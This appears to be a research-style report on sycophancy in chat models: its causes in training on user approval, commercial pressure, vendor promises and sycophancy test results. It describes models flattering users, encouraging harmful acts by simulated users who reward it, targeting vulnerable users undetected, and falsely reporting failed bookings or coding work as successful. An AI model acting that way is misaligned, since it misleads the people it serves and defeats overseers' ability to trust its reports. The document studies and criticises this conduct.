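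There is little real data on how a model changes when training gives more weight to user approval, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial that varied this weight. The team trained a chat model to earn "Love" reactions, which users could give a message by pressing a button, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each. Relative to a version with no weight on the reaction, a moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and a heavy one by 28%. The heavily weighted model also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The team found that the signal mainly changed the model's personality. The trial supports the idea that more weight on approval produces more approval and some side effects, but it did not measure agreement with false beliefs.

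### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement above its starting level. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the average weight of agreeing answers to that of correcting answers, divided by β. Where training would not have raised agreement, the penalty is zero. They prove that, of all policies that keep agreement from rising above its starting level, the penalised one is closest to the policy ordinary training would have produced.

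In the worked example, the penalty equals the reward gap, which is 0.08 at w = 0.4 and 0.32 at w = 0.6. In both cases, agreement returns to 30%. It does not fall to the 5% reached with the primary signal alone, because the method guarantees only that training does not increase sycophancy. A model that was sycophantic before reinforcement learning therefore remains sycophantic.

The developer also needs to know which users hold false beliefs and which answers agree with those beliefs. That is feasible when a user believes antibiotics cure colds, but much harder when a user describes their divorce. If the system that detects agreement misses some kinds, such as a one-sided choice of facts in a neutral tone, training may push the model toward them.

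Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who lowered sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement signal under best-of-N selection. It remains to be tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder ones do. A penalised model scores lower on the original reward, so if that reward includes users' approval, a vendor that chooses releases by thumbs-up rates may count the correction as a loss.

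Shapira and colleagues also say their analysis supports replacing human choices with written rules or judgments by other models. But rules written by a model can also reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta researchers had a Claude model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for this.

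The researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 such values, once with rubrics that emphasised each value and once with rubrics that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. At step 10, the difference was 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. Still, a developer can introduce a bias toward agreement without collecting any user feedback.

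### When the person who asked also gives the rating

Raters might favour agreement because it feels kind, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter a good deal, and that feedback is therefore most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, so a user who believes antibiotics work for colds also rates the answer that corrects this belief, whereas a hired rater may know the belief is wrong.

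The Meta comparison offers some indirect evidence. Voters on Chatbot Arena are real users, while the Anthropic data came from paid crowdworkers acting as users. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. As the stakes for the user rose from low to high, the preference increased from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic data.

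Authorship alone can't explain this contrast, because the Anthropic crowdworkers had also held the conversations they judged. But they lacked a personal stake in the answer, and that may matter more than authorship. The datasets also differ in their models and instructions. A proper test would have authors and strangers rate the same answers to the same prompts.

Clicks are also biased in ways unrelated to the user's beliefs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, reports that people often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. They also tend to skip the button when the model asks a clarifying question and click it once they get a concrete answer. A reward model trained on these clicks therefore scores long answers above useful questions. This is a serious flaw in an adviser, since good advice often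 depends on facts the user has left out.

The *CharacterFlywheel* team compared this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem and decided against using such a model directly as a reward. It kept the clicks as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. The best-of-N theorem implies that this ranking still favours whatever the clicks favour, though probably less strongly when other scores also count.

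Researchers had warned about training on user feedback in November 2024, five months before OpenAI's update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on a small Llama model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers retrained the model on those ratings over several rounds. Within a few rounds, it encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, if those users rewarded encouragement. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the simulated user could not see the error.

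In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their descriptions and gave everyone else sensible advice. Williams and colleagues argue that this is a particular danger of user feedback. A model usually has no information about a hired rater, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average, but it can infer a good deal about a user from the conversation that user will rate.

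Standard tests often failed to detect the harm. The trained models scored about the same as before on two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Safeguards had mixed results. After the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

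These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. Production teams have since reported much milder problems, such as needless goodbyes and a bias toward pleasantries. OpenAI's update was worse than that, but even a simple sycophancy test would probably have caught its general flattery. Sycophancy targeted at vulnerable users would be harder to catch, and it could also pass an A/B test, since those users would be as satisfied as everyone else.

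### Other suspected causes of the April update

User ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy in chat models generally. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

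The largest single increase in agreeableness after preference training was 11.7 points, on a test of agreement with users' opinions. It came from a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, so training can evidently make a model more agreeable even when the reward isn't based on approval.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples matters more than users' preferences. However, they studied small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so human approval may have influenced those examples indirectly. The finding also concerns how sycophantic a finished model is, whereas the April episode was a sudden change in a model that OpenAI had trained long before. The finding helps explain why GPT-4o flattered people at all, but is less useful for explaining why the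 flattery got so much worse in a week.

It does make OpenAI's "fresher data" a more plausible cause. If the new material included fine-tuning examples with a warmer or more deferential tone, it could have raised agreement before the reward had any effect. In the worked example with w at 0.4, raising the base policy's agreement rate from 30% to 40% raises the final rate from 39% to 50%. OpenAI named the data as a possible contributor but didn't describe its contents or say at which stage of training it was added.

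Memory could have made the model more agreeable without any retraining. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the researchers gave 14 models a message designed to invite agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user before it. Adding the user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase appeared in every model, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI had updated. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

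This was a deliberate stress test with synthetic profiles, so it doesn't show how much real memories matter. The result is consistent with OpenAI's cautious statement about memory.

The system prompt is the least likely cause, since its "vibe" instruction apparently predated April. But the retrained model may have followed that instruction more closely, which would also help explain why OpenAI changed the prompt first.

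Of these possible causes, the thumbs signal is the best supported. Both OpenAI and its employees pointed to it, and the theorem shows how it could have made the model more agreeable. But the theorem cannot show how much of the change the signal caused. That depends on how OpenAI weighted its signals, what rewards went to answers that agreed with users and to answers that corrected them, and how the model behaved before training. OpenAI has published none of this information.

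Even with complete records, OpenAI could not simply divide the blame among its changes. In the worked example, two equal changes together raised agreement from 5% to 39%, or 34 points. Removing either one lowers agreement to 16%, so each seems responsible for 23 points, which adds up to 46, more than the actual rise. If the changes are added one at a time, whichever comes first seems to cause 11 points and the other 23. With user feedback, memory and fresher data as possible causes, OpenAI would have to compare eight versions of the model to test every combination, and it would still need a rule for dividing the part of the rise that only the combination produced.

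## The case that competition rewards agreeable models

OpenAI decided how much weight to give its users' ratings and could have given them less, but critics of the industry argue that competition discourages such restraint. They see the April update as an extreme result of ordinary commercial pressure. In their account, people enjoy validation as they read it, and vendors measure that enjoyment, along with how often people come back, and use the figures to train models and choose which version to release. The harm from bad advice comes later and often falls on someone else, so it doesn't appear in the figures. They conclude that a vendor that makes its model franker will lose users to one that doesn't.

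The best-known version of this argument comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Their October 2025 preprint said that users' preference for sycophantic answers creates "perverse incentives" for people to rely on such models and for training to favour sycophancy. It added that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy, since it encourages adoption and engagement. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, compared the effect to the feedback loops of social media. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

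The experiments in the Science study directly support only the first step of the argument. Participants rated their likelihood of using the sycophantic model again 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues did not study how companies make decisions, so the rest of the argument depends on evidence about the companies themselves.

### What OpenAI counts

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because the company had until then judged its work by how impressive the research was. Two years later, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

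OpenAI rejects the comparison with social media. It said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

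How often users return is a better measure of good service than how long they spend. Someone who settles a tax question in two minutes and comes back next week with another was probably served well. But someone who comes back because ChatGPT took their side in every quarrel raises the return rate just as much, and the vendor can't tell the two apart without looking at the conversations.

Small differences in how many users return also add up. Suppose one vendor keeps 96% of its users each month and a rival keeps 95%. After a year, the first still has 61% of its original users and the second has 54%. If part of that gap comes from the first vendor's flattery, the second has a reason to copy it. Copying it would remove the first vendor's advantage, but then either vendor would fall behind if it stopped alone. Critics therefore blame competition as well as individual companies' choices.

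In a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, people involved in training GPT-4o said that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. They also said that staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT gained other features over the same period, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

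Usage figures don't measure harm to third parties, such as the other person in a quarrel, and they can make harm to users look like success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Some had used it for hours every day. OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of distress, so these people would have appeared in its usage figures as some of its most loyal customers.

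OpenAI had some evidence of this problem before the April update. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it is a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign that the product is helping.

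### The Code Orange of October 2025

The last step of the argument, that a vendor loses users if its model is franker, is the hardest to show. The closest evidence is the reaction to GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

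In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the reporters that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Customers could soon choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

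OpenAI made its model less validating, then worried about losing ground and offered a warmer one, roughly as the critics would predict. But a vendor can try to gain 5% more daily users by making its product faster, cheaper or more capable, and the reporters do not quote Turley asking for more flattery. They also give no evidence that dissatisfied users moved to a more sycophantic rival. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in the reporters' account to 900 million by February 2026, a figure cited in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). It might have grown faster with a more agreeable model, but the less validating one did not cause an overall loss of users.

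### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, so ads can't explain the update, but they may have since strengthened the incentive to make the model agreeable. OpenAI published its advertising principles on 16 January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in adults on the Free and low-priced Go plans would see them. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that they would be labeled and kept separate from answers, and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. It does not show ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

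OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly, reaching $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide*. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reported in October that ads would reach 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The August figure was still only about 2.5% of the company's revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. An analyst quoted in cash.ch's *Werbegeschäft von OpenAI wächst* thought OpenAI might miss its 2026 target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue, which would give the company a reason to push advertising harder.

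Ads let a vendor earn money from free users' conversations. Without ads, an extra conversation uses the vendor's computing power and earns nothing unless the user later subscribes. One of OpenAI's principles is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Reece (2026), a software developer, quoted it on his blog and replied that a company making money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* expresses doubt that customers would punish OpenAI for going too far, since Google search, Instagram and YouTube have kept growing while their ads frustrate users.

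The way advertisers pay somewhat weakens the link between advertising and flattery. According to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*, most campaigns pay for clicks or results such as sales, so a long, consoling conversation about a break-up earns little unless the user clicks on an ad. The rule on mental health should also keep ads out of some conversations where false agreement is most dangerous.

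A model could still please both the user and the advertiser. Someone who asks whether they can afford a new car is more likely to click on a loan offer after an encouraging answer. Digiday reports that financial services rose from 2% to 13% of US spending on ChatGPT ads between April and September 2026. If OpenAI preferred model versions that bring in more revenue per user, it could end up favouring encouraging answers even without any influence from advertisers. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful, which should rule this out, and there is no evidence that it has done otherwise. Vendors can also choose not to sell ads, as Anthropic has with Claude, although it still has to attract and keep paying customers.

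### Leaderboards ranked by votes

Vendors also compete for places on public rankings, some of which depend on ordinary users' votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The votes feed a leaderboard that many people cite as a measure of quality, so a high place is useful publicity.

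Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a brand they already like, but it also means vendors get no credit for a reputation for candour. A voter who reads that their business plan has a serious flaw can't know that the model has been right about such things before. Like a thumbs-up, the vote comes before anyone knows whether the plan worked. The Meta researchers found that Arena voters tend to prefer the more agreeable answer.

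Vendors can also tune their models to voters' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some providers privately tested many variants of a model on the Arena and published only the best performer, according to the summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. If voters lean toward agreement, the winning variant will tend to be more agreeable than the average one, even if nobody at the company intended this. Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed companies' closed models to visitors more often than open ones, which gave those companies more data on what voters like.

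*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that such leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries". That is probably too sweeping, because voters who ask for working code can run it, and flattery won't make up for a program that crashes. The bias should be greatest for advice and opinions, where voters have little to check an answer against. Replacing the voters with AI judges would not necessarily remove it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that, on 100 prompts in which the user stated an opinion, language models used as judges favoured sycophantic answers more than human annotators did.

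### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice withdrawn GPT-4o from people who wanted to keep it, which suggests strong demand for an agreeable model. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI did this within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, or within days according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it.

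On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people, and the Wall Street Journal said it could be several hundred thousand. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, and some tried to build their own copies. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, told the Journal that "getting rid of it is evil".

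The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o. As Mint noted, only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for each new chat. If one user in twenty paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice, which is still a small minority. But OpenAI said the protest had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and control over tone. Some people who had wanted GPT-4o may have stopped choosing it because the newer models gave them enough of what they liked.

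People who wanted GPT-4o back did not necessarily want false agreement. OpenAI said subscribers had asked for more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Syracuse University researcher who found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to save the model. Many of the other posts may have been about users' working habits or the loss of a product they paid for.

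Users' tastes also differ. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users found flattery irritating and wanted the model to get to the point, while people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirmation. Ahmed is the researcher who had compared chatbots to social media. Reddit posters are not a representative sample of all users, so the study shows that both groups exist but not how large they are.

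A vendor may be able to satisfy the second group with warmth alone. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, though that figure describes GPT-5 before OpenAI released the warmer versions. The article also cites a study from City University of New York and King's College London, which found that GPT-5.2, one of those warmer versions, was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Safety is broader than sycophancy, but the finding suggests that OpenAI could restore some warmth without bringing back the worst of GPT-4o's behaviour.

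The restoration in August 2025 supports the critics, because a vocal group of paying customers reversed a decision within days and then influenced the models that everyone else received. The retirement is harder for them to explain, since OpenAI gave up a model that its own staff credited with growth. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that one reason was that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain. OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits by then, so its reasons may have been partly financial, but it had evidently begun to weigh harm against gains in use.

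### How far the pressure goes

Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. If competition always rewarded more agreement, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. The researchers sent each model the same 60 opening messages, each of which described a decision, such as how to divide an investment, and said which way the user was leaning. The typical model was about as sycophantic as the one in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it.

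The results are evidence against a race toward ever more flattery, but they are compatible with a market that settles well above zero. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer close to the amount of validation users like best, since their participants did not prefer a more sycophantic version. As an invented example, suppose that 50 + 4*s* − *s*² per cent of users return the next day, where *s* is the amount of flattery. The return rate is 50% with no flattery, peaks at 54% when *s* is 2, and falls back to 50% when *s* is 4. Vendors that compete on return rates will move toward 2 and stop there. If the harm from bad advice rises with *s* but does not affect whether people return, competition will not bring vendors below 2.

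The test is limited because it used only first replies, mostly to questions about economic decisions, and people may want more validation when they ask about a marriage than about a portfolio. A flat trend also can't show whether vendors stop because users don't want more validation or because the vendors fear for their reputation.

Competition could even help users if the models had different faults. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) presents a formal model in which people who can choose among several imperfect AI models get many of the benefits of a perfectly aligned one. The analysis is highly stylised and assumes the AI models are misaligned in different ways. Vendors that train on the approval of similar users will probably produce models that all err toward agreement. Switching between them would then help users little, unless at least one vendor found it worthwhile to sell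 a franker model.

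## The case that customers and reputation restrain flattery

The April update also provides the best evidence that customers and reputation restrain flattery. Despite the good trial results, OpenAI began removing the flattering model three days after the rollout finished, without waiting for a court or regulator to act. Users had posted screenshots, journalists had spread them, and the embarrassment outweighed the good usage figures. In its first post about the rollback, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

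On this view, the rollback was an ordinary correction that happened unusually fast. Customers who need correct code, figures or legal text will pay for correctness, and firms can test a model before buying it. A vendor known for flattery loses trust in everything else it sells. Customers who want warmth can get it from a model that still tells them when they are wrong.

The strength of this restraint depends mainly on how often customers notice flattery. In an invented example, a flattering answer makes customers who don't notice the flattery 4 percentage points more likely to renew, and customers who do notice it 20 points less likely. If *p* is the share who notice, the average effect on renewals is 4(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 4 − 24*p*, points. Flattery therefore reduces renewals if more than one customer in six notices it. Renewals fall by 17.6 points if 90% notice, as they might with broken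 code, but rise by 2.8 points if only 5% notice, as they might with advice about a marriage.

### Work that customers can check

In programming, the closest thing to flattery is a false report of success, which pleases customers until they check the code or it fails. Vendors test for such reports and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents on a model's tests and risks that they issue at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering misled the user in 17% of a set of difficult coding tasks, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool that a task required, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier flagship, misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra.

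OpenAI chose tasks likely to produce false reports, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. One would expect this trend if customers punish errors they can catch. But OpenAI also says people can't properly supervise a model that misreports its work, a reason unrelated to sales.

OpenAI also advertises correctness. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), it told customers that answers to prompts about finance, medicine and law were 68% less likely to contain a factual error than the previous model's. It also offered "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". The 68% comes from an internal test in which a language model with web access looks for errors, according to the release's system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Another test in that card reuses conversations in which customers had flagged a factual mistake, so complaints about one model help OpenAI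 judge the next, although customers can only flag mistakes they have noticed.

Businesses can test models for flattery before they pay for them. eMarketer's *Sycophant AI*, a market research note written after the April episode, warned that models which validate users without criticism create serious risks for companies. A law firm worried about this could take 200 old contracts in which its lawyers had found errors, submit each one to every vendor's model with a remark that everything looks fine, and count how many of the errors each model still pointed out.

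The result would apply only to the version the firm tested. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, optimised for everyday conversation, and kept an older version with the same name in its work and coding products. Nothing suggests that the chat version flatters people more. But a vendor that can tune the two separately can satisfy businesses that check the model's answers without changing what it offers people who ask about a quarrel. Yang and colleagues also found that, in open models, training for correctness doesn't necessarily reduce agreement elsewhere.

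### What a name for flattery costs

Some customers say that flattery puts them off. In *Uncontrollable and Formulaic Sycophancy from Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the model kept praising them after they had asked it to stop, and that this had "significantly reduced my willingness to use the model". In *Ask HN*, a February 2026 thread on a forum for programmers, another user described the flattery of Google's Deep Think as "very much in the 4o feeling way", using GPT-4o's name as shorthand for the fault in a competitor's model ten months after the rollback. These are only two posts, and neither shows that the writer stopped paying.

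Vendors' advertising is better evidence, because companies rarely boast of reducing something they think their customers like. OpenAI listed "minimizing sycophancy" among GPT-5's significant advances. *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) reports Google's announcement that Gemini 3 "shows reduced sycophancy". *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude 4.5 models beat all the other leading models it tested on sycophancy. All three companies evidently believe that a reputation for sycophancy is bad for business. It is less clear that customers dislike the behaviour when nobody calls it sycophancy.

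Vendors may also be able to offer warmth separately from agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities, and it has done so. *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities* reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, wanted ChatGPT to "feel like yours", since some people prefer direct and neutral answers and others do not. If customers can choose a friendly tone, a vendor has less need to please them by agreeing. But earlier research found that training models to be warm also made them more sycophantic, so the two don't separate by default. A vendor could show that it had separated them by publishing a sycophancy score for each personality.

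### OpenAI's promises and what became of them

OpenAI made its other promises in the two posts that explained the rollback. On 29 April it said it would change how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". On 2 May it said that faults in behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some models, in which volunteers would give feedback before launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

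OpenAI clearly kept its promise to test for sycophancy when it released GPT-5 three months later, because the system card gives the scores. The August 2026 card has no sycophancy score among its tests of behaviour, and there is none in the Astra card's chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. Both cards instead report tests of mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which simulated users press the model over long conversations. Those tests cover some of the most dangerous results of flattery, but a model could pass them all and still tell every user that their business plan is brilliant. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests privately, since it promised to run them but not to publish them.

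OpenAI has largely kept its promise to give notice of small updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for modest changes, such as an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. OpenAI was slower in 2025, when it changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October but did not publish the document covering the change, *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), until 27 October.

OpenAI has been less forthcoming about limitations. In August 2026, the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test. The system card reports this, but the public announcement, which most customers are more likely to read, does not mention it.

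That launch is also a public test of the promise that bad behaviour can block a release. OpenAI went ahead because its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It had made a similar decision in April 2025, when it gave good results from live users more weight than a warning from another source. But the 2025 results mainly showed that users liked the model, whereas in 2026 OpenAI looked for bad answers. The self-harm test also uses deliberately difficult conversations, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more harm in ordinary use.

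Before Astra's release, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use of the model, but the reason was Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not flattery. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it held back any launch because a model flattered people, which would be the clearest proof that the promise covers sycophancy.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI gives more weight to long-term satisfaction, because it doesn't publish those weights. Quick approval still plays some part. The GPT-5 system card says that the router, which decides which GPT-5 model answers a question, learns from how often people prefer a response, as well as from measured correctness. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has used an alpha phase. It had promised one only "in some cases", and the user trials it cites for GPT-5 and for the August 2026 models are A/B tests and "online experimentation".

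### How vendors score their own models

OpenAI's fullest sycophancy figures are from August 2025. One test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and might draw out a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast model that replaced it 0.052, and the reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model's answers than in GPT-4o's among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

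These are large reductions, and the sample of live answers helps check that the model doesn't do well only on prepared questions. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of scorer judged the finished model, a good result partly shows that the model had learned to avoid what the scorer penalizes. The April trial had a similar weakness.

OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model assigned the sycophancy scores, or how closely the scores matched human judgment. For the same card's test of factual errors, it used a model and reported 75% agreement with human assessors. It also gives the live results only as relative changes, so a 69% fall could mean that sycophantic answers dropped from 10% of the total to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

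The later cards don't continue this series. The emotional reliance test instead measures the share of a model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it changes its policies, data and graders. Customers therefore can't use the published scores to tell whether ChatGPT flatters them more or less than it did in August 2025.

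Anthropic says in the card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it treats sycophancy as part of its wider alignment assessment. The company reported that each of its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions. It has also released Petri, a free tool in which one language model holds test conversations with another and a judge model scores the results. The claim that the 4.5 models beat their rivals comes from Petri's sycophancy test in November 2025, which Anthropic designed but others can run on any vendor's models to check the ranking. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's results on user wellbeing as comparable to those of Opus 4.8, a comparison that does not cover other vendors' models.

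Google's claim about Gemini 3 is the hardest to assess because the quoted wording includes no figure and no mention of the test used, who or what scored it, or which kind of sycophancy decreased.

A buyer can't rank the three vendors from these statements, since a score of 0.052 on OpenAI's test has no equivalent on Anthropic's. The companies also differ in how much they disclose. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards omit many things that Anthropic's include. A vendor that publishes more gives critics more to quote, so judging vendors by the faults they admit could penalise the most open one.

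### What outsiders have found

In 2025 Anthropic ran its auditing tools on its own models and those of its competitor OpenAI, in one of the few tests of several vendors' models by a single team. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. The finding is more credible because it counted against Anthropic's own products. However, it covers models from early summer 2025, and both companies have since replaced their leading models.

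The independent tests that include newer models are narrower or less well documented. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 answers from eight variants of Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific any refusal was. The audit used seven categories of prompts designed to provoke bad answers and compared three sets of safeguards. Keough argues that pass-or-fail tests hide the degrees between a frank answer and a sycophantic one. Because the audit covers only Gemini, it can track changes in Google's models but can't rank them against other vendors'.

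Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, includes models from several vendors. In April 2026 it listed sycophancy rates of 68 for Gemini 3 Flash, 53 for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and 34 for GPT-4o. If the rates are right, GPT-5.2 is more sycophantic than GPT-4o, contrary to what OpenAI's own tests would suggest. If "n=100" means 100 test items, each rate has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 19-point gap between the two models. But the table doesn't define a sycophantic answer or say which version of GPT-4o it covers, so it is better treated as a reason for further tests than as a finding.

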